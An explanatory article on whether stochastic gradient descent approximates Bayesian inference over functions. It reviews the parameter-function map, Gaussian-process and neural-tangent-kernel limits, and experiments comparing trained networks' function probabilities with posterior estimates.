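# Does stochastic gradient descent approximate Bayesian inference over functions?

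## What is being claimed about gradient descent and Bayesian inference?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and reweights the hypotheses by how well each one accounts for the data. Nobody designed SGD to do this, but since about 2018 several researchers, many of them at the University of Oxford, have argued that the two give nearly the same results if the prior is the distribution over functions that a network computes when its weights are random. If they are right, most of what determines how a network will treat new inputs is in place before training begins.

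### Why fitting the data is not enough

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers called weights. In supervised learning, the training set S consists of m pairs (x_i, y_i), such as images and their labels. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on S are from the labels. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts with random weights, computes the direction that lowers the loss fastest on a small random batch of training pairs, moves the weights a short step in that direction, and repeats with a new batch. Large networks trained this way routinely reach zero training error, meaning they classify every example in S correctly.

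Zero training error barely constrains a network's answers on other inputs. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd from even handwritten digits, then tested them on 100 more. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label those 100 images, and a network with enough weights can express any of them while still fitting the training images perfectly. Choosing uniformly among these labellings would get half of the new images wrong on average, but the networks trained with SGD got only about 2 percent wrong.

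So something in the network or its training makes some functions more likely to be learned than others that also fit the data. This is called inductive bias. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) restates the textbook lesson that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help in some circumstances and fail in others. Researchers disagree about where the bias of neural networks comes from. It could come from the way SGD moves through the space of weights, or it could already be present in the way weights map to functions.

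### Prior, posterior and optimiser probability

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) introduced the parameter-function map, which sends each weight setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function.

In this literature, a classifier's "function" usually means the list of labels it assigns to a fixed, finite set of inputs, the training set plus a small test set. Two networks that agree on all of those inputs count as the same function even if they disagree on every other input. This definition makes the probabilities of functions measurable, but experiments that use it cannot detect differences in behaviour that appear only outside that set.

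Now draw the weights at random from some simple distribution p(θ), typically the Gaussian that practitioners use to initialise a network. The prior over functions is the probability that the result computes f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

Here 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so P(f) is the share of weight space, as measured by p, that f occupies. Next comes the likelihood, which is as blunt as a likelihood can be. P(S|f) is 1 if f(x_i) = y_i for every training pair and 0 if f gets even one of them wrong. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over functions:

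P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

The denominator P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all functions that fit S. Conditioning on the data therefore gives zero probability to functions that don't fit S and divides the probability of each remaining function by P(S). If f and g both fit S and f was a thousand times as probable as g before training, f is still a thousand times as probable afterwards.

The optimiser probability describes what SGD does in fact. Let P_SGD(θ'|θ, S) be the probability, over the random order of the data, that training from starting weights θ ends at weights θ'. Then

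P_SGD(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[f_θ' = f] P_SGD(θ'|θ, S) p(θ) dθ dθ'

An experimenter can estimate how likely training is to produce each function by training the same network many times from fresh random weights and counting how often each function comes out. Mingard and colleagues trained the network 10^4 to 10^6 times per experiment. They normally stopped each run after the first pass through the data that ended with zero training error.

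It is also possible to sample from P_B exactly, though the procedure is hopelessly slow in most cases. It draws weights at random, checks whether the network fits S, and repeats with fresh weights until one does. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, call this algorithm "guess-and-check" and identify it as rejection sampling, a standard technique in statistics. For a function f that fits S, the probability that the first t − 1 draws fail and draw t produces f is (1 − P(S))^(t−1) P(f). Summing over all t gives P(f)/P(S), which is the posterior probability of f.

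The average number of draws until a success is 1/P(S). With a prior that gave every labelling equal probability, 100 binary training labels would need about 10^30 draws. A prior that favours the true function needs far fewer. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the expected number of draws is at most 1/p, where p is the prior probability of the function that generated the labels.

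The central claim is that P_SGD(f|S) ≈ P_B(f|S). This isn't obvious, because the two probabilities measure different sets of weights. P_B measures the region of weight space where the network already computes f. P_SGD measures the basin of attraction of f, the set of starting points from which training ends up at f, and nearly all of those starting points compute something else. Mingard and colleagues say they would not expect the two to match for an arbitrary learner. Their argument for neural networks is heuristic. If the regions for different functions differ in size by many orders of magnitude, the function with the largest region will probably also have the largest basin, because other influences on training are too small to make up the difference. By this reasoning, the match should get worse where the prior is less lopsided.

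This claim is distinct from a related one, the volume hypothesis, which is that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that generalise badly. The volume hypothesis concerns only P_B, so it could be true even if SGD samples from a quite different distribution. SGD could also sample faithfully from a posterior that generalises badly.

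### A case with three functions

Suppose exactly three functions fit the training data, with prior probabilities of 10^-3, 10^-5 and 10^-9. Their sum is P(S) = 0.001010001, so guess-and-check succeeds about once in 990 draws. Dividing each prior probability by the sum gives the posterior. The table compares the posterior with the probabilities of a hypothetical optimiser that differs from it. It also lists a hypothetical error rate on new data for each function.

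| Function | Prior mass | Posterior | Optimiser | Optimiser ÷ posterior | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 10^-3 | 0.9901 | 0.9700 | 0.98 | 2% |
| f2 | 10^-5 | 0.0099 | 0.0299 | 3.0 | 5% |
| f3 | 10^-9 | 0.00000099 | 0.0001 | 101 | 50% |

Average test error is 2.03 percent under the posterior and 2.09 percent under the optimiser, a difference few experiments would detect. Yet the optimiser produces f3 a hundred times as often as the posterior would. Someone who trained a thousand networks would most likely never see f3, and so would have no reason to suspect a discrepancy. Guess-and-check would need about a million successes, or a billion draws, to produce f3 once.

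### Four strengths of the claim

"SGD is approximately Bayesian" can therefore mean quite different things, and people on both sides of the debate move between them.

- Equal average test error. Networks trained with SGD and samples from the posterior make mistakes at about the same rate. This is compatible with their being different functions. If f1 and f2 in the table both had an error of 2 percent, an optimiser could swap their probabilities and leave the average where it was.
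- Correlated function probabilities. Functions with a higher posterior probability tend to come out of training more often. The invented optimiser passes this test, since it ranks the three functions correctly.
- Near-equal probabilities for common functions. For the functions that make up most of the posterior, P_SGD and P_B agree within some stated factor. The optimiser above passes if the factor is ten and fails on f2 if it is two.
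- Near-equal probabilities for rare functions. The same holds for functions that the posterior makes very improbable. Here the optimiser fails badly.

SGD and Bayesian inference can agree on common functions and still disagree on rare ones. If the probability of f1 is slightly too low, the probability left over for other functions is still enormous compared with that of f3. Equal average error is enough to forecast test accuracy, but forecasting whether training will ever produce a particular unlikely function requires agreement on rare functions.

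Mingard and colleagues argue that P_SGD and P_B are nearly equal for common functions, and report that the two typically agree within a factor of ten. They call this agreement "to first order", on a logarithmic scale. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training set can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. A factor of ten is small against that range, but it is still the difference between a function appearing in one run in a hundred and one run in ten. They could not measure P_SGD for functions with high error, and only conjecture that it falls off exponentially, as P_B does.

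### What would count as a sample

The claim concerns functions, but it is easily confused with a stronger claim about weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues, for example, base their theory on the informal assumption that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". If the final weights follow the posterior over weights, the functions follow the posterior over functions, but the functions can follow their posterior even if the weights do not follow theirs. Training that stops as soon as the last example is correct will tend to leave the weights near the edge of the region that fits, where a random draw would seldom land, and it might still return each function at the right rate. In networks with the common ReLU activation (which passes positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero), multiplying the weights into a neuron by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten changes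 the weights without changing the function. Evidence that SGD settles in unusual places in weight space is therefore not by itself evidence against the claim about functions.

Two other things are also called "Bayesian" but are not posterior samples. One is the posterior average. To make the best prediction for a new input, a statistician takes a vote among all the functions that fit the data, weighting each by P_B(f|S). In the example, f1 has 99 percent of the weight, so it always determines the prediction. A single trained network corresponds to a single draw, which would be f2 about one time in a hundred. Buzaglo and colleagues stress the difference because they prove that a single draw generalises well with high probability, which is a stronger result than a bound on the error averaged over draws.

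The other rule picks the single most probable hypothesis. Applied to functions, it always returns f1. Applied to weights, it can behave very differently, because it depends only on the probability density at a point and not on the volume around it. Under a flat prior, all weight settings that fit the data tie. Under a Gaussian prior with equal variance for every weight, the rule picks the fitting setting with the smallest norm, whichever function that setting computes. So even if we prove that gradient descent converges to a small-norm solution, we learn little about whether it samples functions in proportion to their volume.

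### Computing the posterior with a Gaussian process

Guess-and-check is too slow for realistic training sets, so most comparisons rely on a neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Neal proved in 1994 that a network with one hidden layer and independent random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide, and later work extended the result to deep and convolutional networks. In this limit, the network's raw outputs ỹ on any finite list of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with density proportional to exp(−½ ỹᵀK⁻¹ỹ). Each entry K_ij = k(x_i, x_j) of the covariance matrix depends on the two inputs, the architecture and the variance of the random weights. Once K is known, conditioning on the training data requires only linear algebra if the experimenter treats the labels as numerical targets with Gaussian noise. The experimenter then draws outputs for the test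 inputs from the resulting distribution, gives positive values one label and the rest the other, and counts how often each function appears.

The convenient assumption of Gaussian noise on numerical targets differs from the all-or-nothing likelihood defined above, and using the all-or-nothing likelihood with an NNGP requires a further approximation. The NNGP also describes a network of infinite width. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared it with a real network that had two hidden layers of 784 neurons each. They found very close agreement on the probabilities of labellings, though on only ten images at a time. Pakman and colleagues object that infinite-width approximations do not directly apply to finite, practical networks. Reported values of P_B therefore nearly always come from an approximation.

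### Evidence that the prior favours simple functions

The claim would be of little interest if P(f) were flat, since a flat prior leaves a learner guessing at chance. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured P(f) directly in a network small enough to sample. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output, so each function is a string of 128 bits and there are 2^128 possible functions. They drew up to 10^10 random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. A few appeared very often and most never appeared. The frequencies followed a simple rank law. Extended to all 2^128 functions, the law implies that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude, but 10^10 draws can cover only about ten of them, and the rest is extrapolation.

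The frequent functions were simple ones. The ideal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string, but no algorithm can compute it, so the researchers used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. They obtained similar results with several other measures. The data satisfied a bound from algorithmic information theory, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the estimated complexity and a and b do not depend on f. The bound implies that any bias must be toward simple functions, but it does not show that a map is biased, since a flat distribution also satisfies it.

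Buzaglo and colleagues use redundancy to explain how uniformly random weights can give such a lopsided prior. Suppose a network has 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, with 1,100 weights that can each be −1, 0 or 1. It can compute a function that needs only two hidden neurons if we fix the 20 weights into those neurons and all 100 weights out of the hidden layer, 98 of them at zero. The other 980 weights then have no effect, so at least 3^980 settings compute this function. For a function that needs 50 neurons, the same count guarantees only 3^500. These are lower bounds, so their ratio doesn't measure the actual imbalance, but they show where it comes from.

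None of this proves that the prior makes trained networks generalise, because some other property of the network might be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the prior's role by changing it. In networks with the tanh activation, raising the spread σ_w of the random weights weakens the prior's preference for simple functions. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with σ_w = 8 generalised much worse than those with σ_w = 1 on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones.

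What surprised me less than it might is how little weakening it takes.

The number of functions of complexity K grows like 2^K. If each has probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this at σ_w = 1. If each instead has probability of about 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 are together 2^10, or about a thousand, times as probable as those of complexity near zero. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions together had most of the probability.

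Changing σ_w does not fully isolate the effect of the prior, since σ_w also sets where SGD starts and so may alter the course of training. Generalisation also declined as σ_w rose in larger networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, but there the researchers could not compute the likelihoods they had used in the small system. They ask only why large networks generalise at all, and they leave room for SGD to add useful biases of its own, probably by shaping the network's internal features to the data. They write that much of the recent progress in foundation models such as GPT-4 likely comes from these additional biases.

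## Do trained networks find the functions the posterior favours?

Testing whether P_SGD(f|S) ≈ P_B(f|S) requires both probabilities for the same functions. Earlier researchers had mostly compared average test error, which can match even when the functions differ. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues compared the probabilities function by function, using small networks trained on images, film reviews and radar readings.

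### Measuring the two probabilities

The main experiment used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each. Every run used the odd-or-even MNIST problem, with the same 10,000 training images and the same 100 test images. The researchers discarded runs that never reached zero training error. The remaining networks all agree on the training images, so only their predicted labels for the 100 test images distinguish one function from another.

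They estimated the posterior from the NNGP, the infinitely wide version of the same network. How hard this is depends on the loss function. With mean squared error (MSE), the network learns to output numbers close to 1 for one class and −1 for the other. They gave the NNGP the same targets, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.002. This makes the posterior Gaussian, so they could sample labellings of the test images directly from it.

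Most practitioners instead train classifiers with cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving low probability to the correct label. Mingard and colleagues argue that the all-or-nothing likelihood is the best match for training with this loss until no errors remain. Under that likelihood, the posterior keeps an NNGP draw only if all 10,000 training outputs have the right sign. This restricts the Gaussian to one corner of a 10,000-dimensional space, and the result is no longer Gaussian. No formula gives P(S), the probability that a draw lands in that corner, and random draws would almost never land there.

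They therefore used expectation propagation (EP), a standard method that replaces each sign condition with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors in turn until the means and variances are approximately right. EP can estimate the probability of any list of labels. They applied it to the training labels to get P(S) and to the training and test labels together to get P(f), then divided P(f) by P(S).

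EP estimates the ratios between functions' probabilities reasonably well, but it tends to underestimate the absolute probabilities. To compensate, the researchers multiplied the EP estimates for each system by a constant that made them sum to one. The constant was 3.59 for the MNIST network and about 115,000 for the network trained on film reviews. Because this rescaling sets the overall level, the cross-entropy results are evidence only about relative probabilities. The MSE results are more trustworthy, and most of the numbers below come from them.

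The researchers also made the hidden layers wide relative to the input, to stay near the limit where the NNGP is exact. Narrow networks might match their own posteriors just as well, but the researchers could not have shown this with their method.

### The main result

With MSE loss, the researchers trained the network a million times with SGD and drew a million samples from the NNGP. SGD misclassified 1.88 percent of the test images on average, and the NNGP misclassified 1.61 percent. The two samples had 913 functions in common, out of about 10^30 labellings that fit the training set. Those 913 functions account for 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the NNGP draws. The same few tens of functions make up 90 percent of the probability for each method.

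This is strong evidence that SGD mostly finds the functions that the posterior favours, at least in this system. However, about 23,000 SGD runs ended at functions that the NNGP never produced, while only about 400 NNGP draws landed on functions that SGD never found. If the two distributions were identical, these counts would be about equal. SGD therefore gives more probability than the NNGP does to functions that are rare under the NNGP. The cause could be SGD itself or the use of an infinitely wide network to represent a finite one (the neural tangent kernel, an infinite-width model of gradient descent, also missed functions that SGD found).

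A million runs cannot measure probabilities much below 10^-6, so for most functions the researchers could estimate only the posterior probability, P_B. They flipped a chosen number of the test images' correct labels at random and used EP to estimate P_B for the resulting labelling. On average, P_B fell roughly exponentially as the number of errors grew. The posterior can generalise only if P_B falls steeply, because bad labellings vastly outnumber good ones. More than half of all labellings of 100 images get between 47 and 53 of them wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong. The probabilities of all labellings should sum to 1. The estimates gave a total of about 0.1, which the researchers found encouraging given how few labellings they had sampled.

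The agreement was easier to achieve than the figure of 10^30 labellings suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that their networks' errors on different test images were almost independent, and that the chance of an error varied by many orders of magnitude between images. For both SGD and the NNGP, multiplying the probabilities for individual images predicted the probabilities of whole functions well. Suppose five images were hard and the networks nearly always classified the other 95 correctly. The 2^5 = 32 possible labellings of those five would then hold nearly all the probability, and SGD would match the posterior over functions if it matched the error rate on each of the five. This is roughly consistent with a few tens of functions holding 90 percent of the probability.

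I would not dismiss the result on these grounds, since SGD had no obvious reason to get those frequencies right. 

But the agreement covers only a few ambiguous digits from the same collection as the training images, so it is weak evidence about unusual inputs. A second set of 100 MNIST images gave similar results. The method is impractical for larger test sets, because doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of runs needed.

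### Other networks and other data

The researchers repeated the comparison with several architectures, datasets and variants of SGD. These are the results with MSE loss, where "shared" functions are those that both methods found:

| System | Optimiser | Optimiser error | NNGP error | Optimiser probability on shared functions | Posterior probability on shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
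| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | SGD | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
| IMDb reviews, LSTM | Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Ionosphere, fully connected | Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across every part of an image. The researchers trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures that they split into two classes. SGD and Bayesian inference agreed almost perfectly, but both assigned over 99 percent of the probability to a single function, so the result shows little about whether they agree on other functions.

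Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image, made the most probable function with one error more probable both under the posterior and under Adam, a popular variant of SGD. This comparison used cross-entropy and therefore EP. The correlation between the two probabilities was strong, though the points lay further from equality than with MSE.

The researchers trained an LSTM, a network that reads text in sequence and keeps an internal memory, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used 45,000 reviews for training and 50 for testing. The LSTM's average error was close to the NNGP's, but the two methods shared far fewer functions than on MNIST. The researchers had only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 NNGP draws, so both lists of functions are surely incomplete.

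The Ionosphere dataset consists of radar readings, with 301 used for training and 50 for testing. Nearly every Adam run ended at a function that also appeared among the NNGP draws, but more than half of the NNGP draws gave functions that Adam never found. On MNIST, the optimiser's results were spread more widely than the NNGP's. Different sample sizes and optimisers may explain part of this reversal, but the reversal doesn't support the idea that one simple correction would make the posterior predict training accurately.

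Adagrad, another variant of SGD, matched the NNGP more closely with more training data. On MNIST with MSE loss, Adagrad's errors were 2.68, 1.24 and 1.14 percent for 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 training images, and the NNGP's were 5.29, 1.98 and 1.61 percent. With 1,000 images, only about 40 percent of the Adagrad runs produced functions that also appeared in the NNGP samples. Some of the improvement with more data is probably an effect of sampling, because more data concentrates the probability on fewer functions and samples of a fixed size then cover more of it. Sampling does not explain why Adagrad's error was about half the NNGP's with 1,000 images.

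### Checks in a very small network

In a small enough network, drawing random weights and checking whether they fit the training data can replace the NNGP. Mingard and colleagues used the network with seven binary inputs that Valle Pérez and colleagues had built to measure the prior. They picked seven target functions simple enough for random weights to produce reasonably often, trained on 32 of the 128 possible inputs, and drew 10^10 random weight settings for comparison. They counted two networks as the same function only if their outputs matched on all 128 inputs.

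SGD's probabilities correlated with the exact posterior and were of a similar size for every target. With cross-entropy, SGD gave the most probable function about twice the probability that the posterior did. This difference is tiny compared with the range of the probabilities, but the researchers note that it can noticeably change average test error when one function dominates. They also found that EP badly underestimated functions' probabilities for more complex targets. Some of the mismatch in their larger cross-entropy experiments may therefore come from error in the estimated posterior, and SGD may be closer to the true posterior than it appears in those plots.

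Valle Pérez and colleagues had already compared training with an estimated posterior in this network, using a more complex target. They trained on 118 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 functions that fit any one training set, and averaged each function's probability over many training sets. Plain SGD failed to reach zero error on this task, so they used Adam and their own method, advSGD, which selects a training example more often if the network has recently got it wrong. The probabilities from both methods agreed closely with the estimated posterior, with some scatter, when the random weights and biases of the prior had a spread of 10. (A bias here is a constant added to a neuron's input.) With a spread of 1, the correlation was significantly worse.

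This sensitivity is a problem for the claim, because the researchers had to choose the spread. They say the best spread is the one that best approximates SGD's behaviour, but a prior chosen that way is partly fitted to the result it is supposed to predict. Mingard and colleagues removed most of this freedom by using the network's initialisation distribution as the prior over weights, with a small spread added for the biases.

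Valle Pérez and colleagues reported another sign that SGD may diverge from Bayesian inference. In larger networks, the trained weights had about a tenth of the variance assumed in the prior. The two variances need not be equal, because fitting the data changes the weights. But they also raised the possibility that SGD finds flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely increase it, more often than the volume of those regions would predict. SGD would then have a bias that the parameter-function map does not capture.

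Their indirect evidence looks better. For a posterior sample trained on m examples, a result called the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the expected test error ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

If the prior gives a training set high probability, the posterior's error is guaranteed to be low. If SGD samples like the posterior, its error should obey the same bound. A fully connected network trained on 10,000 images had an error of 3.1 percent on MNIST, against a bound of 16.9 percent, and 34.1 percent on CIFAR-10, against a bound of 51.8 percent. The error and the bound rose together as the researchers randomised more of the labels. But the bounds are so loose that SGD could satisfy them and still do considerably worse than the posterior, as it did with random labels.

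### Training on partly random labels

Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 percent of the MNIST training labels and repeated the MSE experiment with 50 test images and 100,000 runs. Compared with clean labels and the same number of test images, SGD's average error rose from 2.64 to 13.4 percent, and the NNGP's rose from 3.22 to 5.80 percent. The functions that both methods found held 99.3 percent of the posterior's probability but only 24.3 percent of SGD's, so about three in four SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior draws.

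The researchers probably used SGD for this result. They label the plot as SGD in both the main text and an appendix, but one sentence of the main caption refers to "the Adam optimiser". Mingard and colleagues' 2020 version has the same inconsistency. The optimiser is also unclear in the headline experiment, where an appendix plot labelled Adam has the same loss, batch size and 1.88 percent error as the main plot, which is labelled SGD.

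Even the weakest version of the claim, that average test errors are equal, fails here, whichever optimiser was used. This result can also be used to test the researchers' explanations for the match in the clean case.

### Why the probabilities might match

The first explanation is the heuristic from the previous section. When the volumes of functions differ by many orders of magnitude, the function with the largest volume probably also has the largest basin of attraction.

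When volumes span a huge range, a tight correlation between them and the sizes of the basins of attraction is compatible with sizeable errors about any particular function. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the volumes have a standard deviation of s across functions, and the size of each function's basin equals its volume times an independent random factor whose base-10 logarithm has a standard deviation of d. The correlation between the two sets of logarithms is then s/√(s² + d²). With d = 1, so that a typical discrepancy is a factor of ten, the correlation is 0.98 if s = 5 and 0.45 if s = 0.5, although the discrepancies for individual functions are equally large in both cases.

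The second explanation, called the "arrival of the frequent", comes from evolutionary biology. Many RNA sequences fold into the same shape, much as many weight settings compute the same function, and some shapes have far more sequences than others. Mingard and colleagues (Louis among them) cite work by Schaper and Louis predicting that evolution will reach a shape with a probability roughly proportional to its share of all sequences. Mingard and colleagues prefer this analogy to one from physics, in which a noisy system settles into equilibrium, because they stop training as soon as the errors reach zero and equilibrium may take prohibitively long to reach. The analogy is imperfect because mutations explore at random, while SGD follows a gradient that depends on the data. They call the parallel intriguing and say that it needs further exploration.

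Both explanations imply that the match should weaken when the posterior is less lopsided, and the researchers interpret the noisy-label result this way. Their EP estimates do show the posterior falling less steeply with the number of errors once some labels are random. But the posterior in the failed comparison was still extremely lopsided. There are about 10^15 ways to label 50 images, and the shared functions received 99.3 percent of the NNGP draws. There can be at most 24,300 of these functions, because together they account for that many SGD runs. If a posterior that concentrated isn't lopsided enough, the heuristic needs a threshold, and neither explanation includes one.

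The number of possible functions helps to explain why SGD made more errors than the NNGP. The NNGP got an average of 2.9 of the 50 images wrong, and SGD got 6.7 wrong. Suppose for simplicity that all the images were equally hard and that errors were independent. A particular labelling with three errors would then be about a quarter as probable under SGD as under the posterior, and a particular labelling with seven errors about nine times as probable. Both discrepancies are within a factor of ten, the level of agreement that Mingard and colleagues reported for common functions with clean labels. SGD's error rate is still more than twice as high, because there are about 100 million labellings with exactly seven errors and only 19,600 with exactly three.

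Part of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. The NNGP conditions on training outputs very close to 1 or −1, whereas the researchers stopped SGD once every output had the right sign. At that point, a network might only barely fit a randomly labelled image. With clean labels and cross-entropy, training for another 64 passes brought Adam closer to the estimated posterior, but the researchers report no such run with noisy labels.

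Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may matter more in systems with intrinsically higher error, and suggest studying such systems. Most of their comparisons use two-class problems on which a trained network makes few mistakes. By their own reasoning, SGD should follow the posterior most closely on these problems.

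## Is the match exact for very wide networks?

The arguments for expecting SGD to match the posterior in ordinary networks are heuristic, and we can't use them to predict how close the match should be. For linear models, gradient descent provably returns exact posterior samples. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models, so we might expect an exact match there too. The proof does hold for them if we train only the last layer, but it fails if we train every layer, as practitioners normally do.

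### A proof for linear models

Suppose a model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has two weights, whose starting values are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Its only training example has input (1, 1) and target 2, so the model fits whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2.

With the squared loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², the derivative with respect to either weight is w₁ + w₂ − 2. Every step of gradient descent therefore moves both weights by the same amount, and their difference d = w₁ − w₂ never changes. If training starts at (0.9, −0.5), the sum is 1.6 too low, so each weight rises by 0.8 and training ends at (1.7, 0.3). In general, training ends at (1 + d/2, 1 − d/2), where d is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2.

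Bayesian inference gives the same answer. The sum and difference of two independent Gaussians with equal variance are themselves independent, so conditioning on a sum of 2 doesn't change the distribution of d. Each training run is therefore one exact draw from the posterior.

The argument works for any number of weights. The gradient of the squared loss is a combination of the training inputs, so training moves the weights only in directions that the data constrain. In every other direction the weights keep their random starting values, which matches the posterior. Splitting the data into batches makes no difference, because each batch's gradient is also a combination of training inputs.

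Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani called this procedure "sample-then-optimize" in a 2017 paper for the workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) restates the result for noiseless linear regression with more weights than data points. The result also depends on the prior. If w₁ had a starting variance of 4 in the example above, the posterior mean of d would be 1.2, but gradient descent would still leave the mean at 0.

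Training must also run to convergence. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) cautions that gradient descent with a finite step size may give only an approximate sample in practice. If the Bayesian model assumes noisy labels, the experimenter has to add random noise to each target and penalise the weights' distance from their starting values, neither of which is part of ordinary training.

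### What changes when every layer learns

A network's output is not linear in its weights, but it is almost linear over small enough changes to them, and the wider the layers, the less each weight has to change to fit the data. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved this for squared loss and a small enough learning rate. The largest gap between the network and its linear approximation during training shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the width n grows.

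The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how the approximate model learns. For two inputs x and x′, it is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x. In an ordinary network Θ changes during training, but at infinite width it stays fixed.

If we train only the last layer, the network is exactly linear in the trained weights, and its hidden layers serve as a fixed set of random features. Θ then equals K, the covariance of the NNGP, and Lee and colleagues show that the trained networks are exact samples from the NNGP posterior.

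If we train all the layers until the loss reaches zero, an infinitely wide network that starts as the random function f₀ ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − Y)

where X and Y are the training inputs and targets. A posterior sample can also be written as a random function plus a correction, a form that *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows to be equivalent to sample-then-optimise. For the NNGP without label noise it is

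f(x) = f₀(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − Y)

Both formulas correct the starting function to fit the training data, but how the correction spreads to other inputs depends on Θ for gradient descent and on K for Bayesian inference. Lee and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on all layers produces a Gaussian distribution over functions that is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. They give a possible exception when K and Θ are proportional, as they are if the activation function is the identity and there are no biases.

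*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains the mismatch. In the linear approximation, all the randomness of the starting function comes from the last layer. Training the earlier layers gives the function more ways to change, but those layers add no matching randomness at the start.

We can imitate this with the two-weight model. Let w₁ stand for the last layer and start at random, as before, and let w₂ stand for the earlier layers and start at 0. Gradient descent still moves both weights equally, so a run from (0.9, 0) ends at (1.45, 0.55). A Bayesian whose prior fixes w₂ at 0 would instead conclude that w₁ = 2. The table gives both predictions for a new input, (1, 0).

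| Method | Mean prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior with w₂ fixed at 0 (like the NNGP) | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient descent on both weights, with w₂ starting at 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Posterior with both weights random | 1 | 1/2 |

Gradient descent matches neither posterior. It has the same mean as the posterior with two random weights, but half the variance. For infinitely wide networks, He and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds. Standard training has the same mean as the posterior whose prior covariance is Θ, and its variance is between that posterior's variance and the NNGP's, inclusive.

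They supply the missing randomness by adding a random function to the network before training, which training cannot change. In the two-weight model, this function would be z·x₂, with z drawn from the same Gaussian as w₁. Adding it has the same effect as starting w₂ at z. With this addition, an infinitely wide network trained on all layers gives an exact sample from the posterior with prior covariance Θ.

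This does not support the claim that P_SGD ≈ P_B, because that claim concerns ordinary training and the functions that an ordinary network computes with random weights, and the correction changes both. But it does show where ordinary training departs from a true posterior. He and colleagues trained groups of ten networks on MNIST and averaged each group's predictions. On MNIST test images, the corrected networks made about 0.2 percent more errors than the standard ones. The researchers then mixed in images from NotMNIST, a collection of letters, and counted every answer on those as wrong. Among predictions made with a confidence of at least 0.6, the corrected networks had an error rate more than 15 percent lower, because their predictions on the letters were less confident. A similar test with CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers showed no clear difference.

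On MNIST, the gap between standard training and a posterior was small for familiar inputs and large for unfamiliar ones. Comparisons that use test images from the same collection as the training images would show little of this gap.

### Comparing SGD with both limits

In theory, therefore, even an infinitely wide network should not match its posterior exactly. Mingard and colleagues measured the discrepancy on their odd-or-even MNIST problem by comparing ten million samples from each of the NTK and the NNGP with a million SGD runs.

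The NTK's average test error was 1.69 percent, between those of the NNGP and SGD, but the functions matched less well. The functions in the NTK samples accounted for 77.5 percent of the NNGP's probability and only 65.8 percent of SGD's. All of these functions also appeared in both of the other samples.

A shortage of samples cannot explain the gap. A function with an NTK probability of one in a million would appear about ten times in ten million draws, so it would almost certainly appear at least once. The functions missing from the NTK samples, which together account for about a third of SGD runs, must therefore nearly all have NTK probabilities below one in a million. In this experiment, the NNGP predicted SGD's results far better than the NTK did, even though the NTK is supposed to describe gradient descent.

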